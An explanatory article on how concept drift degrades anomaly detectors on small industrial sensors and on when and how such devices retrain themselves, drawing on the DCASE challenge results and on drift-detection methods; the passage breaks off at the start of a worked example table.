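# Concept drift in deployed anomaly detectors and on-device retraining

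## Anomaly detectors on small devices, and what concept drift means

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal sensor readings look like and reports readings that do not fit. Factories use them to catch failing motors, pumps and fans early, and some now run inside the sensor itself, on a chip with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. What counts as normal can change after installation. In *Addressing Gap Between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, for example, Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2023) recorded the vibration of a 12 cm cooling fan in an office room and then again next to a ventilation fan. The cooling fan was still healthy, but the ventilation fan added vibration, and detectors trained on the office recordings no longer classified the cooling fan as normal at 2,500 revolutions per minute.

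A frozen detector keeps the parameters and alarm threshold it had at deployment, so it can only compare new readings with how the room used to be. The alternative is on-device retraining, in which the sensor device updates the parameters of its own model using data it has just measured.

### From a reading to an alarm

Engineers train these detectors on normal readings alone because they have little else. A healthy machine produces normal data all day, but faults are rare and differ from one another, so even a factory that has recorded a few failures may have no example of the next one. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules for a yearly contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound. The contest's training data reflect this shortage. For each type of machine, there are 990 normal clips from the original condition,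 10 normal clips from a changed one, and no faulty clips. The contest calls this setting unsupervised, while Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, call it semi-supervised because someone has to vouch that the training data are normal.

A common choice of model is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder squeezes the reading into fewer numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the reading from them. In the sensor that Sunaga and colleagues built, a reading is a vibration spectrum of 256 values, which has to pass through 32 hidden nodes. The network cannot copy everything through so narrow a gap, so training leaves it with the regularities of the spectra it has seen. For a reading x of n values and its reconstruction r, the anomaly score is the mean squared error:

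s(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²]

The network reproduces a familiar spectrum almost intact, which gives a low score, and is assumed to distort an unfamiliar one, which gives a high score. Bouman and Heskes prove that this assumption can fail. If every normal reading consists of two equal numbers, a network that has learned to reproduce such pairs may also reproduce, with zero error, a pair of equal numbers a thousand times larger than any in the training data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) traces the opposite failure, in which some normal readings score high, to a lack of capacity. The network keeps what all normal readings have in common and discards what only some of them contain. The score therefore measures how badly a reading fits a learned pattern, and a bad fit can have causes other than damage.

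The device needs an alarm threshold to turn the score into a decision. It reports an anomaly when the score exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends using validation data to weigh the consequences of missed faults against those of false alarms, but counting missed faults requires examples of faults. Without them, an engineer can only look at the scores of normal readings and set the threshold near their upper end, such as at the 90th percentile. (If a sensor scores one reading a second, the 90th percentile means 360 false alarms an hour on a healthy machine, so a real installation needs a higher threshold or some averaging.) *F1-EV Score* (Wilkinghoff and Imoto, 2023) points out that this procedure assumes normal readings will keep producing the same distribution of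 scores as in training, an assumption that fails beside the ventilation fan.

Research papers mostly report a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal reading. With 100 normal and 100 faulty test clips, the AUC is the share of the 10,000 possible normal-faulty pairs in which the faulty clip scores higher. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold first, but it can be misleading here for the same reason. If background vibration adds the same amount to every anomaly score, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but every healthy reading may now lie above the old threshold and set off the alarm.

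Wilkinghoff and Imoto likewise note that an AUC of 1 shows only that some threshold would separate the two groups. Among entries to the 2023 sound contest, they found a correlation of only 0.50 between AUC and the F1-score at the thresholds contestants had submitted. The F1-score penalises both missed faults and false alarms. AUC also averages over thresholds that no operator would tolerate. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) points out that, because anomalies are rare, usually only the thresholds that produce few false alarms are of interest. A good AUC after retraining therefore doesn't show that the device's alarms are good.

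### What changes when data drift

Concept drift is the general name for what happened to the fan. Write x for a reading and y for the true state of the machine, normal or faulty, and let pₜ(x, y) be the probability of meeting that combination at time t. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say that drift occurs when, for some t,

pₜ(x, y) ≠ pₜ₊₁(x, y).

This definition is broad. Faults may become more common as a machine ages, or a familiar fault may begin to sound different. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that any such change is also a change in the joint distribution of x and y. For machines, Nishida and colleagues list speed, load, temperature, microphone placement and background noise among the usual causes. These, together with how the sensor is mounted, make up the machine's operating condition.

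The joint distribution is the product of p(x), how often each reading occurs, and p(y | x), what a given reading means. When the ventilation fan starts up, new spectra appear, but a spectrum that indicated a healthy fan before still does. Only p(x) has changed, which is called virtual drift. If the operator permanently lowers the cooling fan's speed from 2,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute, a spectrum typical of the lower speed no longer indicates that something is slowing the fan, because it is now what the fan should produce. This change in p(y | x) is real drift, and p(x) often changes along with it, as it does here.

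Virtual drift can cause false alarms in an anomaly detector even though the correct label for each reading stays the same. An autoencoder learns the region where normal readings lay during training rather than how to label each reading, so it can flag normal readings that later move outside that region. The word "virtual" is therefore a little misleading for anomaly detectors, because in the standard account virtual drift leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

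The distinction affects what a device can find out by itself. Virtual drift can be detected without labels, but detecting real drift typically requires them, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). A sensor on a machine gets no labels, so it can detect that the spectra have changed, but it cannot tell from the spectra alone whether the cause is a new speed setting or a worn bearing.

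Drift also takes four standard forms over time, which a ventilation fan can illustrate. Drift is sudden if someone switches the fan on and leaves it on, so that one reading comes from the old distribution and the next from the new. It is gradual if the fan runs for a few minutes an hour in April, for longer in May and all day by July. Each reading still comes from either the quiet room or the noisy one, and only the proportions shift. Dust settling on the blades produces incremental drift, in which the spectrum changes slightly each week and the fan spends a long time in neither its old state nor its final one. A fan on a timer, running by day and silent by night, produces recurring drift, because the old distribution keeps coming back. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example of recurrence. Lu and colleagues observe that research on recurring drift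 concentrates on finding the best-matching old concept quickly, while research on the other forms concentrates on limiting the loss of accuracy and recovering fast.

*A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2022) uses cooling-fan recordings to build test streams for three of these forms. All three streams begin with a healthy fan. The sudden stream switches to a fan with holes in a blade at the 120th reading. The gradual stream mixes readings from a fan with a chipped blade with the healthy ones until the 600th reading. In the recurring stream, the chipped blade appears for only 50 readings before the healthy fan returns. The "new concept" is therefore a broken fan in every stream. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm notices change, but it treats a fault as a case of drift. A device that retrained after every lasting change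 would learn the chipped blade as normal.

### One change or many

*What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 70 works on learning in very small devices by how often the data distribution changes after installation and how useful the old data are afterwards.

In the simplest case, the data distribution changes only once, when the device is installed. This happens when a fan sensor is moved from the test bench to a ventilation fan, as long as conditions in the room then stay the same. The device has to learn quickly, but only once, and can then freeze its model.

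In other cases, the data keeps changing, and each change makes earlier data less useful. If a pressure sensor's calibration changes with its surroundings, for example, last year's correction is of little use, so the model should adapt quickly and give old readings less and less weight. Pavan and colleagues use "concept drift" only for this kind of continuing change, whereas Lu and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution as drift.

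A fan with three normal speeds calls for the opposite policy. If the detector adapts to 1,500 revolutions per minute and no longer classifies 2,500 as normal, it will raise a false alarm the next time someone turns the fan up. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and they call methods that learn new conditions while retaining old ones continual learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines a case at Bosch with 25 product configurations over five years. The maintenance models had to cover each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

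Pavan and colleagues give the same formula for both regimes of repeated change and distinguish them only by the assumed value of past knowledge, so someone who knows the machine has to judge whether the old conditions will return. All the anomaly-detection applications in the survey belong to the single-change regime, and the only real-world application it lists under the narrower heading of concept drift is sensor calibration.

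### What a microcontroller allows

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip that uses very little power and often runs on a battery. According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), it typically has between a few kilobytes and several hundred kilobytes of working memory, often less than a megabyte of flash storage, and a clock speed of tens to a few hundred megahertz. Many of these chips lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic. The fan sensor of Sunaga and colleagues uses a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap board with 264 KiB of working memory.

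Flash stores the program, while SRAM, the fast working memory, must hold the data the program is working on (*Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, 2026). A frozen detector can leave its parameters in flash, but one that learns needs SRAM for the parameters it is changing, the input, any stored readings and the intermediate results of the learning step, all at the same time. Pavan and colleagues therefore treat peak SRAM use as the limit on whether learning is feasible on a given chip.

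Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a lot of memory. It computes the error at the output and passes it back through the layers, so the intermediate values from the forward pass, called activations, must stay in memory until the backward pass uses them. *TrainDeeploy* (2026) notes that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, and that training generally needs floating-point numbers, whereas prediction can use small integers. The training set can also be too large to store. The 300 spectra on which Sunaga and colleagues trained a detector for one fan speed take up 600 KiB, more than twice the memory of the Pico.

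Training on a server requires the sensor to transmit its readings, and on a battery-powered sensor the radio is often the main drain on the battery. The fan sensor's radio transmits about 5.47 kilobits per second, so a 1,024-byte spectrum takes roughly a second and a half to send, and the sensor records a new one every second. Sending the 20-byte result of a local decision takes about three hundredths of a second. Computing on the chip also uses power: the Pico draws more than 100 milliwatts when awake and about 7 milliwatts in deep sleep.

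Deployed detectors also lack labels. Nobody marks each reading as normal or faulty, and nobody can test the retrained model before it goes into service, because it does not exist until the device has made it. Sunaga and colleagues give their sensor a train button, which a technician presses to declare the current vibration the new normal. This is a kind of label, and a valuable one if the technician is right. A device that retrains without any such signal has to guess whether its new data is normal.

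Manufacturers already sell chips for this purpose. ROHM's product page *Edge Computing AI MCUs (Solist-AI™ MCUs)* advertises microcontrollers with a small three-layer network that learns on site and adapts to the installation environment. Showing that a device this small can keep its own detector reliable is harder than showing that it can learn. After each change, healthy readings must stay below the alarm threshold and faults must still rise above it, including any fault that developed while the device was adapting.

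## How changed noise and operating conditions degrade a detector

When a ventilation fan starts up beside a monitored cooling fan, a frozen detector can fail in two ways. The noise may shift every anomaly score by about the same amount, which preserves the ranking but makes the alarm threshold wrong. Or it may change the ranking, so that many healthy readings score higher than faulty ones and no threshold separates them. The difference matters on a small device because correcting the threshold means changing only one number, whereas correcting the ranking usually requires a new model.

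### When only the threshold is wrong

Background noise usually pushes scores up, and a simplified autoencoder shows by how much. Suppose the network is linear and can reproduce 32 of the 256 independent directions in which a spectrum can vary, one for each hidden node in the fan sensor. Random noise of variance σ² in every value then puts 32/256 of its power where the network can reproduce it, and the rest ends up in the reconstruction error:

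average score with noise = average score without noise + (1 − 32/256) · σ²

On average, the noise raises the scores of both the healthy and the broken fan by seven eighths of the noise power, so the broken fan still scores higher. The noise also scatters the healthy scores, but in this model the scatter is only about a tenth of the average rise. Real noise tends to be concentrated in a few frequency bands and to come and go, which scatters the scores more.

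Scores can also fall. If a loose mount halves the amplitude of everything the sensor picks up, the squared error of the same linear network drops to a quarter of its previous value, whether the bearing is worn or healthy.

Suppose the scores of healthy readings follow a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations above their mean. About 0.13 per cent of healthy readings exceed it, so a sensor that takes one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, raises about 2 false alarms a day. If noise then raises all scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the new mean. Now 6.7 per cent of healthy readings exceed it, and the sensor raises 96 false alarms a day.

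A fall in the scores is harder to notice than a rise because false alarms nearly stop, so the detector seems to be working better. If a fault's scores average 5 standard deviations above the healthy mean, with the same spread as the healthy scores, the detector catches 98 per cent of the faulty readings. If all scores then fall by 2.5 standard deviations, it catches only 31 per cent. Whether scores rise by 1.5 or fall by 2.5, the model still separates faulty from healthy readings as well as before, and moving the threshold by the same amount in the same direction restores the original rates.

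### When the ranking fails

Noise can also hide a fault. Many sound detectors work on the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Suppose a healthy machine puts 1 unit of energy into a band and a worn bearing adds another unit, raising the level by 3 decibels. If background noise adds 9 units, the same wear raises the total from 10 to 11, an increase of only 0.4 decibels. Its contribution to a squared error is then about fifty times smaller, so the faulty machine's score falls within the range of healthy scores.

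A new operating condition can make healthy readings look faulty. When a fan slows from 2,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute, it goes from 41.7 to 33.3 turns a second, and the vibration peaks tied to its rotation move to lower frequencies. If an autoencoder was trained only at the higher speed, its reconstruction error may increase both where the new peaks appear and where the old ones are missing. A healthy fan at the lower speed can then get a higher anomaly score than a fan with a chipped blade at the higher speed.

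The table continues the illustration. Its last column gives the share of faults the detector catches after an engineer resets the threshold to bring false alarms back to 0.13 per cent.

| Change (illustration) | False alarms, old threshold | Faults caught, old threshold | AUC | Faults caught, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 98% | 0.9998 | 98% |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 6.7% | almost 100% | 0.9998 | 98% |
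| All scores fall by 2.5 | almost 0% | 31% | 0.9998 | 98% |
| All scores scatter twice as widely | 6.7% | 84% | 0.96 | 31% |
| Noise masks the fault, which now averages only 1 above normal | 0.13% | 2% | 0.76 | 2% |
| Healthy scores rise by 4, faulty ones stay | 84% | 98% | 0.76 | 2% |

The false-alarm rate alone does not distinguish these cases. A rise of 1.5 and a doubling of the spread both produce 96 false alarms a day, but resetting the threshold fixes only the rise. *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (Saengthong and Shinozaki, 2026) describes a wider spread as a common effect of noise and changed operating conditions. It analyses detectors that score a new recording by its distance from the nearest stored normal recording. Louder frequency bands have more weight in the usual distance measure, so noise in a few bands can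 determine both which stored recording is nearest and its measured distance. As a result, scores for normal recordings vary with the noise.

Computing the AUC from healthy and faulty readings that both come from the new condition separates the cases. If this AUC is as high as before, a new threshold is enough. If it has dropped, the detector has become worse at ranking faulty readings above healthy ones. A new threshold cannot repair the ranking because it leaves the scores unchanged, and a single rescaling that preserves their order cannot repair it either. Repairing it requires changing how readings are converted into scores, which means changing the model or its input.

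Some machines alternate between operating conditions. For a fan with two speeds, a detector may reliably rank anomalies above normal data at each speed but produce scores on different scales, so one threshold won't work for both. Recalibrating the scores separately for each speed can then be enough, provided the device can detect the current speed.

A deployed sensor can track the average and spread of recent scores, but it has no known faults with which to compute an AUC. It therefore cannot detect masking if the healthy scores don't change, as in the fifth row of the table. An engineer who has recordings of a fault can test for masking by mixing them with the new background noise and scoring the result. If the noise masks the fault completely, retraining won't make it detectable, and the device needs a longer recording or a better-placed sensor.

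### How the DCASE Challenge measures the loss

Since 2021, Task 2 of the DCASE Challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound, has tested detectors under changed conditions. The organisers call the original condition the source domain and the changed one the target domain, and they provide 10 training clips per machine from the target domain. In the final test, contestants score 200 clips per machine without knowing which domain each clip comes from, and they must use a single threshold for both domains. Since 2023, the final test has also used types of machine, such as coffee grinders, that do not appear in the development data, so contestants cannot tune their systems on faulty examples of those machines beforehand.

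For each machine, the organisers compute an AUC for the source domain, an AUC for the target domain and a partial AUC, which considers only thresholds that flag at most 10 per cent of normal clips. The contest reports all three as percentages, so 50 is chance. The official score is their harmonic mean over all machines. For two numbers a and b, the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the smaller one. A system with 90 in the source domain and 30 in the target domain gets 45, compared with an ordinary average of 60.

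The organisers also supply a baseline autoencoder that reads five consecutive frames of 128 frequency bands (640 values) at a time. One version uses the mean squared error as its anomaly score, and a second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account the usual size of the errors and how they correlate. The second version computes this distance with the error statistics of the source clips and again with those of the target clips, then keeps the smaller result.

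The target AUC, as Nishida and colleagues define it, compares normal clips from the target domain with faulty clips from both domains. This suits a contest with a single threshold, but a low target AUC can result solely from a shift in scores between domains.

The fan in the 2025 development data shows how large this effect could be. The Mahalanobis baseline has an AUC of 78 for it in the source domain and 39 in the target domain. A shift in scores could produce both numbers with no loss of ranking within either domain. For example, if scores are normally distributed and the AUC within each domain is 62, the change of condition could raise all target scores, normal and faulty, by 1.8 standard deviations. Many normal target clips would then score higher than faulty source clips, which would lower the target AUC to 39. Most faulty target clips would score higher than normal source clips, which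 would raise the source AUC to 78. The fan's scores may not have behaved this way, but the contest's AUCs are not enough to determine how much of any loss a new threshold for the target domain would have repaired.

The same arithmetic may help explain why, among the top 20 teams, those with a higher source AUC tended to have a lower target AUC (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). Of 35 teams, 25 beat the baselines in the target domain and six in the source domain, but only four did both.

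### Results by machine in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the AUC of the better baseline in each year, which was the Mahalanobis version in 2025 and the mean-squared-error version in 2026. The last two columns are harmonic means of the source and target AUC. The figures come from the result pages of DCASE (2025) and DCASE (2026).

| Year | Machine | Baseline, source | Baseline, target | Baseline, combined | Winner, combined |
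|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Automatic bin | 77.3 | 52.6 | 62.6 | 80.6 |
| 2025 | Band sealer | 76.4 | 32.7 | 45.8 | 64.2 |
| 2025 | Coffee grinder | 75.0 | 40.4 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| 2025 | Home camera | 86.2 | 42.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| 2025 | Polisher | 70.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 68.8 |
| 2025 | Screw feeder | 72.9 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 90.2 |
| 2025 | Toy pet | 69.8 | 50.9 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | Toy remote-controlled car | 55.9 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
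| 2026 | Toy drone | 71.3 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 71.8 |
| 2026 | Toothbrush | 59.0 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 68.4 |
| 2026 | Sewing machine | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 71.5 |
| 2026 | Sander | 67.1 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 69.5 |
| 2026 | Blower and dust collector | 69.5 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 88.6 |

Over all machines, the baseline's AUC in 2025 was 72.0 in the source domain and 47.9 in the target domain. In 2026 it was 66.1 in the source domain and 57.3 in the target domain. The difference varies widely between machines. AUC is 44 points lower in the target domain for the band sealer and almost unchanged for the toy car, whose faults the baseline hardly detects in either domain. For the screw feeder and the blower, AUC is higher in the target domain. As the contest defines AUC, lower anomaly scores throughout the target domain would raise the target AUC, but on a real machine with a fixed threshold they would cause missed faults.

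In 2025, the winner's official score was 61.6, compared with 56.5 for the baseline. In 2026, the winner scored 70.2 and the baseline 59.8. The machines differed between the two years, so the higher score in 2026 does not show progress. The 2025 winner did worse than both the baseline and chance on the toy car.

Contestants also submit a yes-or-no decision for every clip, and these decisions show how badly thresholds can be misplaced. In 2025 the Mahalanobis baseline flagged every clip of all eight machines as faulty. In 2026 two entries had almost the same AUC for the blower, 79.5 and 80.0, but one flagged every clip, while the other caught about 13 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms. The winning system caught every faulty blower clip, but its precision of 61 per cent means it also flagged about 65 of the 100 normal ones. These decisions don't count towards the official ranking,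 so the teams had little reason to choose their thresholds carefully. Still, a factory that installed any of these systems as submitted would have had a poor blower alarm, despite a respectable AUC.

The 2025 contest data come partly from IMAD-DS, a multi-sensor dataset of industrial machines under changing conditions, and the 2024 data include recordings made with the same set-up. But the contest uses only sound recordings, so its results do not show whether another kind of sensor would have preserved the ranking in cases where the microphone did not. An accelerometer bolted to a housing probably picks up less room noise than a microphone does, although the ventilation fan also disturbed the vibration sensor used by Sunaga and colleagues.

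### A second microphone as a noise reference

In 2025 the organisers gave contestants 100 extra clips per machine, of either the machine alone or the background noise alone. A factory can make such recordings only if it can stop the noise or the machine. The 2026 contest drops this requirement and uses two microphones recording simultaneously, one near the machine and one farther away. The distant microphone should pick up less of the machine and relatively more of the noise, so a sound that is strong in both channels is more likely to come from the surroundings.

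In a laboratory, the organisers used both microphones to record each of the five machines in the final test. They then played noise from factories and suburbs through loudspeakers and recorded it with the same arrangement. The baseline does not use the distant microphone.

Kim (2026), in *Noise-Aware Reference Denoising for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, used the second channel to remove noise with a method that might run on a small processor. The method estimates the steady noise floor in each channel, then uses these estimates to work out, for each machine, how noise at the distant microphone relates to noise at the near one. It subtracts the predicted noise from the near recording, with a lower limit to avoid removing too much. The prediction uses the noise floor rather than the full distant recording because some machine sound also reaches the distant microphone, and subtracting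 that sound would remove part of the signal. An autoencoder with a Mahalanobis score then scores the denoised recording for anomalies.

Kim's best entry scored 60.2, against 54.8 for the organisers' Mahalanobis baseline. The largest gains were on the toothbrush, where AUC rose from 41.6 to 53.4, and the sewing machine, where it rose from 50.7 to 61.4. The entry did slightly worse than the baseline on the toy drone. But the organisers' other baseline reached 59.8 using squared error and no second microphone, so changing the anomaly score improved the result nearly as much as removing the noise.

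The winning team used a much more elaborate method. It trained networks on simulated two-microphone recordings to produce features of the clean sound, and then combined several such systems. It also fine-tuned the networks and changed how it computed the anomaly score, so its ten-point lead over the baseline cannot be attributed to the microphone alone. In principle, though, a noise reference adds information about the noise that retraining on the near channel cannot, and so may reveal a fault that is masked in the near recording.

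### What a general detector achieves without retraining

The other way to withstand a change is to build a detector that depends less on the operating condition. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, ran several such systems on the data of five DCASE contests between 2020 and 2025. None of the systems updates itself after deployment. The figures below are averages of AUC and partial AUC over all five contests, four of which include target domains.

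An autoencoder trained separately for each machine scored 56.7. BEATs, a network already trained on general audio, scored 64.5 without any training on the machines. BEATs turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between that list and those of stored normal clips. A network trained to tell machines and their operating states apart scored 66.0. This training makes the network less likely to rely on background noise, because noise is of little use in identifying which machine is running. Autoencoder training doesn't have this effect, because the autoencoder has to reproduce the noise as well as the machine sound.

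Adjusting the scores helped further. One adjustment measures the distance to a stored clip relative to how densely the stored clips around it are packed. With only ten target clips, compared with 990 source clips, a healthy target recording may be far from its nearest match simply because there are few to choose from. Together with a second adjustment, this raised BEATs from 64.5 to 68.7 and the specially trained network from 66.0 to 70.8, without changing either network. These gains suggest that part of the loss in performance in these contests comes from how the scores are scaled, which a device could correct without retraining a network.

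A detector can also store several descriptions of normal operation, score each input against all of them and keep the lowest score, as the Mahalanobis baseline does with its two domains. However, a fault in one condition may resemble normal operation in another. Wilkinghoff and colleagues tested a related case in which the system wasn't told which machine a clip came from and had to find the best match itself. The autoencoder lost about a fifth of its margin over chance, while the networks trained to tell machines apart lost about 2 to 3 per cent of theirs. Storing more conditions therefore works better if the model can also tell them apart.

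Most of these systems are too large for a microcontroller, but general detection does not always require a large network. Saengthong and Shinozaki divide the features of a clip into frequency bands, find the nearest stored match in each band separately, and weight all bands equally in the final score, so a few noisy bands cannot dominate it. They report that this can beat trained autoencoder baselines even when simple hand-designed features replace the network. Storing 1,000 reference clips as 128 numbers each would take 500 KiB at four bytes a number, or 125 KiB at one byte, and a frozen detector can keep them in flash. Searching them still takes time and energy for each reading, and a smaller set might cover the target condition less well.

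Nishida and colleagues likewise found that more computation did not reliably bring a higher score in the 2025 contest. Two entries beat both baselines with fewer arithmetic operations, and the third-placed team trained small models from scratch.

The team that placed second in 2025 used only frozen pretrained networks. Its best entry had an AUC of 69.5 in the source domain and 58.4 in the target domain, compared with 72.0 and 47.9 for the baseline. This reduced the gap between the domains from 24 points to 11, but lowered the source AUC by 2.5 points. Another entry by the same team scored 79.6 and 40.2, so the balance between the domains depends heavily on how a team builds its system. All these systems had ten normal clips from the target domain before the test began. A sensor that is first exposed to new conditions after installation has no such clips unless it records them itself.

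## Deciding when to retrain

When a sensor has to collect its own examples of a new operating condition, the signal to start can come from a technician, a timer, or a drift detector, which tests the stream of readings for a change in their distribution. The device can also update its model at every reading, which requires no signal. The choice among these methods determines which readings go into the new model and how long the outdated model stays in service.

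### Buttons, schedules and constant updating

The train button on the fan sensor is the simplest trigger for retraining. Yamada and Matsutani's *A Lightweight Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* describes a device with a train mode and a predict-only mode, which a field engineer can switch between at any time. The button is also the most informative trigger, because the engineer who presses it vouches for the current readings. But someone first has to notice that the detector is out of date, which is unlikely if lower anomaly scores have stopped its alarms.

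Retraining on a schedule does not require detecting drift first. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, compared scheduled with drift-triggered retraining on 67 series of hourly web traffic from Yahoo and 17 series of server measurements from Amazon. They retrained an autoencoder on a sliding window of recent data, either on a schedule (weekly for Yahoo, daily for Amazon) or only in those periods when a drift detector had found a change. On the Yahoo data, the F1-score was 0.37 without retraining, 0.41 with the drift detector and 0.46 on the schedule. On the Amazon data, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.36 and 0.37.

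The drift detector skipped some updates that would have helped, at least on the Yahoo data. The comparison left out the resources that retraining uses, which matter more on a battery than on a server. The researchers also used labels to remove anomalies from the training data. A sensor that retrains every Sunday has no such labels, so if a bearing begins to wear on Friday, the new model will be trained on readings from the worn bearing as if they were normal.

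Constant updating avoids having to decide when to retrain and suits slow changes such as dust settling on the blades, but it can take a lot of memory and energy. In *Concept drift mitigation on resource-constrained IoT devices via self-learning*, Kargar, Zorbas and colleagues (2025) built an image model for microcontrollers that updates itself at every sample without labels. It needs 608 KB of memory at its peak, more than twice what the Raspberry Pi Pico has, and up to 0.7 joules per sample. At one image a minute, that is up to about 1,000 joules a day, enough to drain a pair of AA batteries in roughly a month.

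Small vibration models take far less time to update. On the Pico, Yamada and Matsutani measured about 25 milliseconds for one training step of a fan model, compared with 149 milliseconds for a prediction. For a sensor like this, the main objection to constant updating is that every reading changes the model, whether or not anything in the room has changed.

### Why the usual drift tests fit a sensor poorly

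The best-known drift detectors monitor a model's error rate. Under the Drift Detection Method (DDM), the system starts training a replacement model when the error rate reaches a warning level and puts it into service when the rate reaches a drift level. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results, compares the error rates in its older and newer parts, and shortens the window when the rates differ too much.

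Both methods require someone to establish which decisions were wrong. Suppose a fan sensor raises 20 alarms in an afternoon. If the ventilation fan caused them, all 20 were errors and the detector needs retraining, but if a blade has cracked, all 20 were correct. An engineer could run ADWIN without labels by feeding it anomaly scores instead of errors, but it would signal a change in either case, because the ventilation fan and the cracked blade both change the scores.

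Other tests compare the readings themselves with a description of the old ones. Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *QuantTree*, divide the space of possible readings into bins. Each step picks one of the values in a reading at random, such as the energy at 40 hertz, and slices off the highest or lowest training readings on that value until the new bin holds its share. With K bins, of which bin k should hold a share πₖ, the test counts the readings yₖ that fall into each bin from a batch of ν new ones:

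T = Σ (yₖ − νπₖ)² / (νπₖ), summed over all K bins

With 16 equal bins, about 15 readings from a normal batch of 235 should fall in each. A new operating condition puts more readings in some bins and fewer in others, which raises the test statistic T. The threshold for T doesn't depend on how the normal data are distributed, so an engineer can compute it beforehand by simulation for a chosen false-alarm rate. SPLL (semi-parametric log-likelihood) instead sorts the training readings into clusters, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each, and tests whether a new batch is improbable under that model.

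These batches are large for a microcontroller. Yamada and Matsutani used 235 fan spectra of 511 values each, which take up 480 kB at four bytes per value, and the Pico has little more than half that much memory.

Quant Tree doesn't strictly need to keep the batch, though. T depends only on the counts, so a device could add one to the right counter as each reading arrives and then discard the reading. Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, in *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams*, describe sequential versions that keep a running average Z for each bin:

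Z ← (1 − λ) · Z + λ · y

Here y is 1 if the new reading falls into the bin and 0 otherwise. The experiments used 32 bins and λ = 0.05, so the device has only 32 running averages to update. The user can also set the average number of readings between false alarms. At one reading a minute, for example, a setting of 14,400 would mean an average of one false alarm every ten days. This average is guaranteed only if the readings are independent, and successive spectra from one machine rarely are.

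The training set is harder to do without, because building the bins requires sorting stored readings. The thresholds that Boracchi and colleagues tabulate are also for training sets of 4,096 or more readings. A server can build the bins before installation, but once a device retrains itself, those bins describe the wrong condition and the device needs new ones.

### The centroid method step by step

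Yamada and Matsutani reduce normal data to an average. Their detector can have several labels, one for each normal pattern (such as each speed of a fan), and a small autoencoder for each label. It gives a new reading the label of the autoencoder with the lowest anomaly score for that reading. Each label's trained centroid is the average of the training readings with that label. The recent centroid is a second average that the detector updates with new readings. For a fan spectrum, each centroid takes about 2 kB.

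1. The device computes the anomaly score of each reading as usual. As long as the scores stay below a set level, which the designer has to tune, the centroids don't move.
2. A score at or above that level opens a check, which lasts for a fixed number of readings called the window.
3. Each reading x in the window moves the recent centroid c of its label to (n·c + x)/(n + 1), where n is the number of readings already in the average. The device then adds one to n and discards the reading.
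4. At the end of the window, the device adds up the absolute differences between trained and recent centroids, over all values and all labels. If the sum reaches the drift threshold, it rebuilds the model. Otherwise it closes the check and waits for the next high score.

To set the drift threshold, the device measures how far each training reading lies from its own centroid, then adds one standard deviation of these distances to their mean. The journal version, *A Sequential Approach to Detect Drifts and Retrain Neural Networks* (Sunaga, Yamada and Matsutani, 2024), makes the number of standard deviations a tuning parameter but leaves it at one.

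The device rebuilds from a fixed number of the readings that come next, without checking whether the machine is healthy. It first picks starting centroids from early readings, as far apart as possible, and each further reading refines them by moving the centroid nearest to it. During the first half of the rebuild, each reading trains the autoencoder whose centroid is nearest. During the second half, each reading trains the autoencoder that gives it the lowest anomaly score. If there is only one normal pattern, the readings need no sorting, and the device trains on whatever the machine produces next.

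In a small example, each reading consists of two numbers, the vibration at the cooling fan's frequency and the vibration at the ventilation fan's. Four training readings, (9, 4), (11, 4), (10, 7) and (10, 1), have their centroid at (10, 4). Their distances from it are 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the drift threshold is 3. The window is four readings long, and the recent centroid starts at (10, 4) with n = 4, before someone switches on the ventilation fan.

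| Reading in the window | Value | Recent centroid | Distance from trained centroid |
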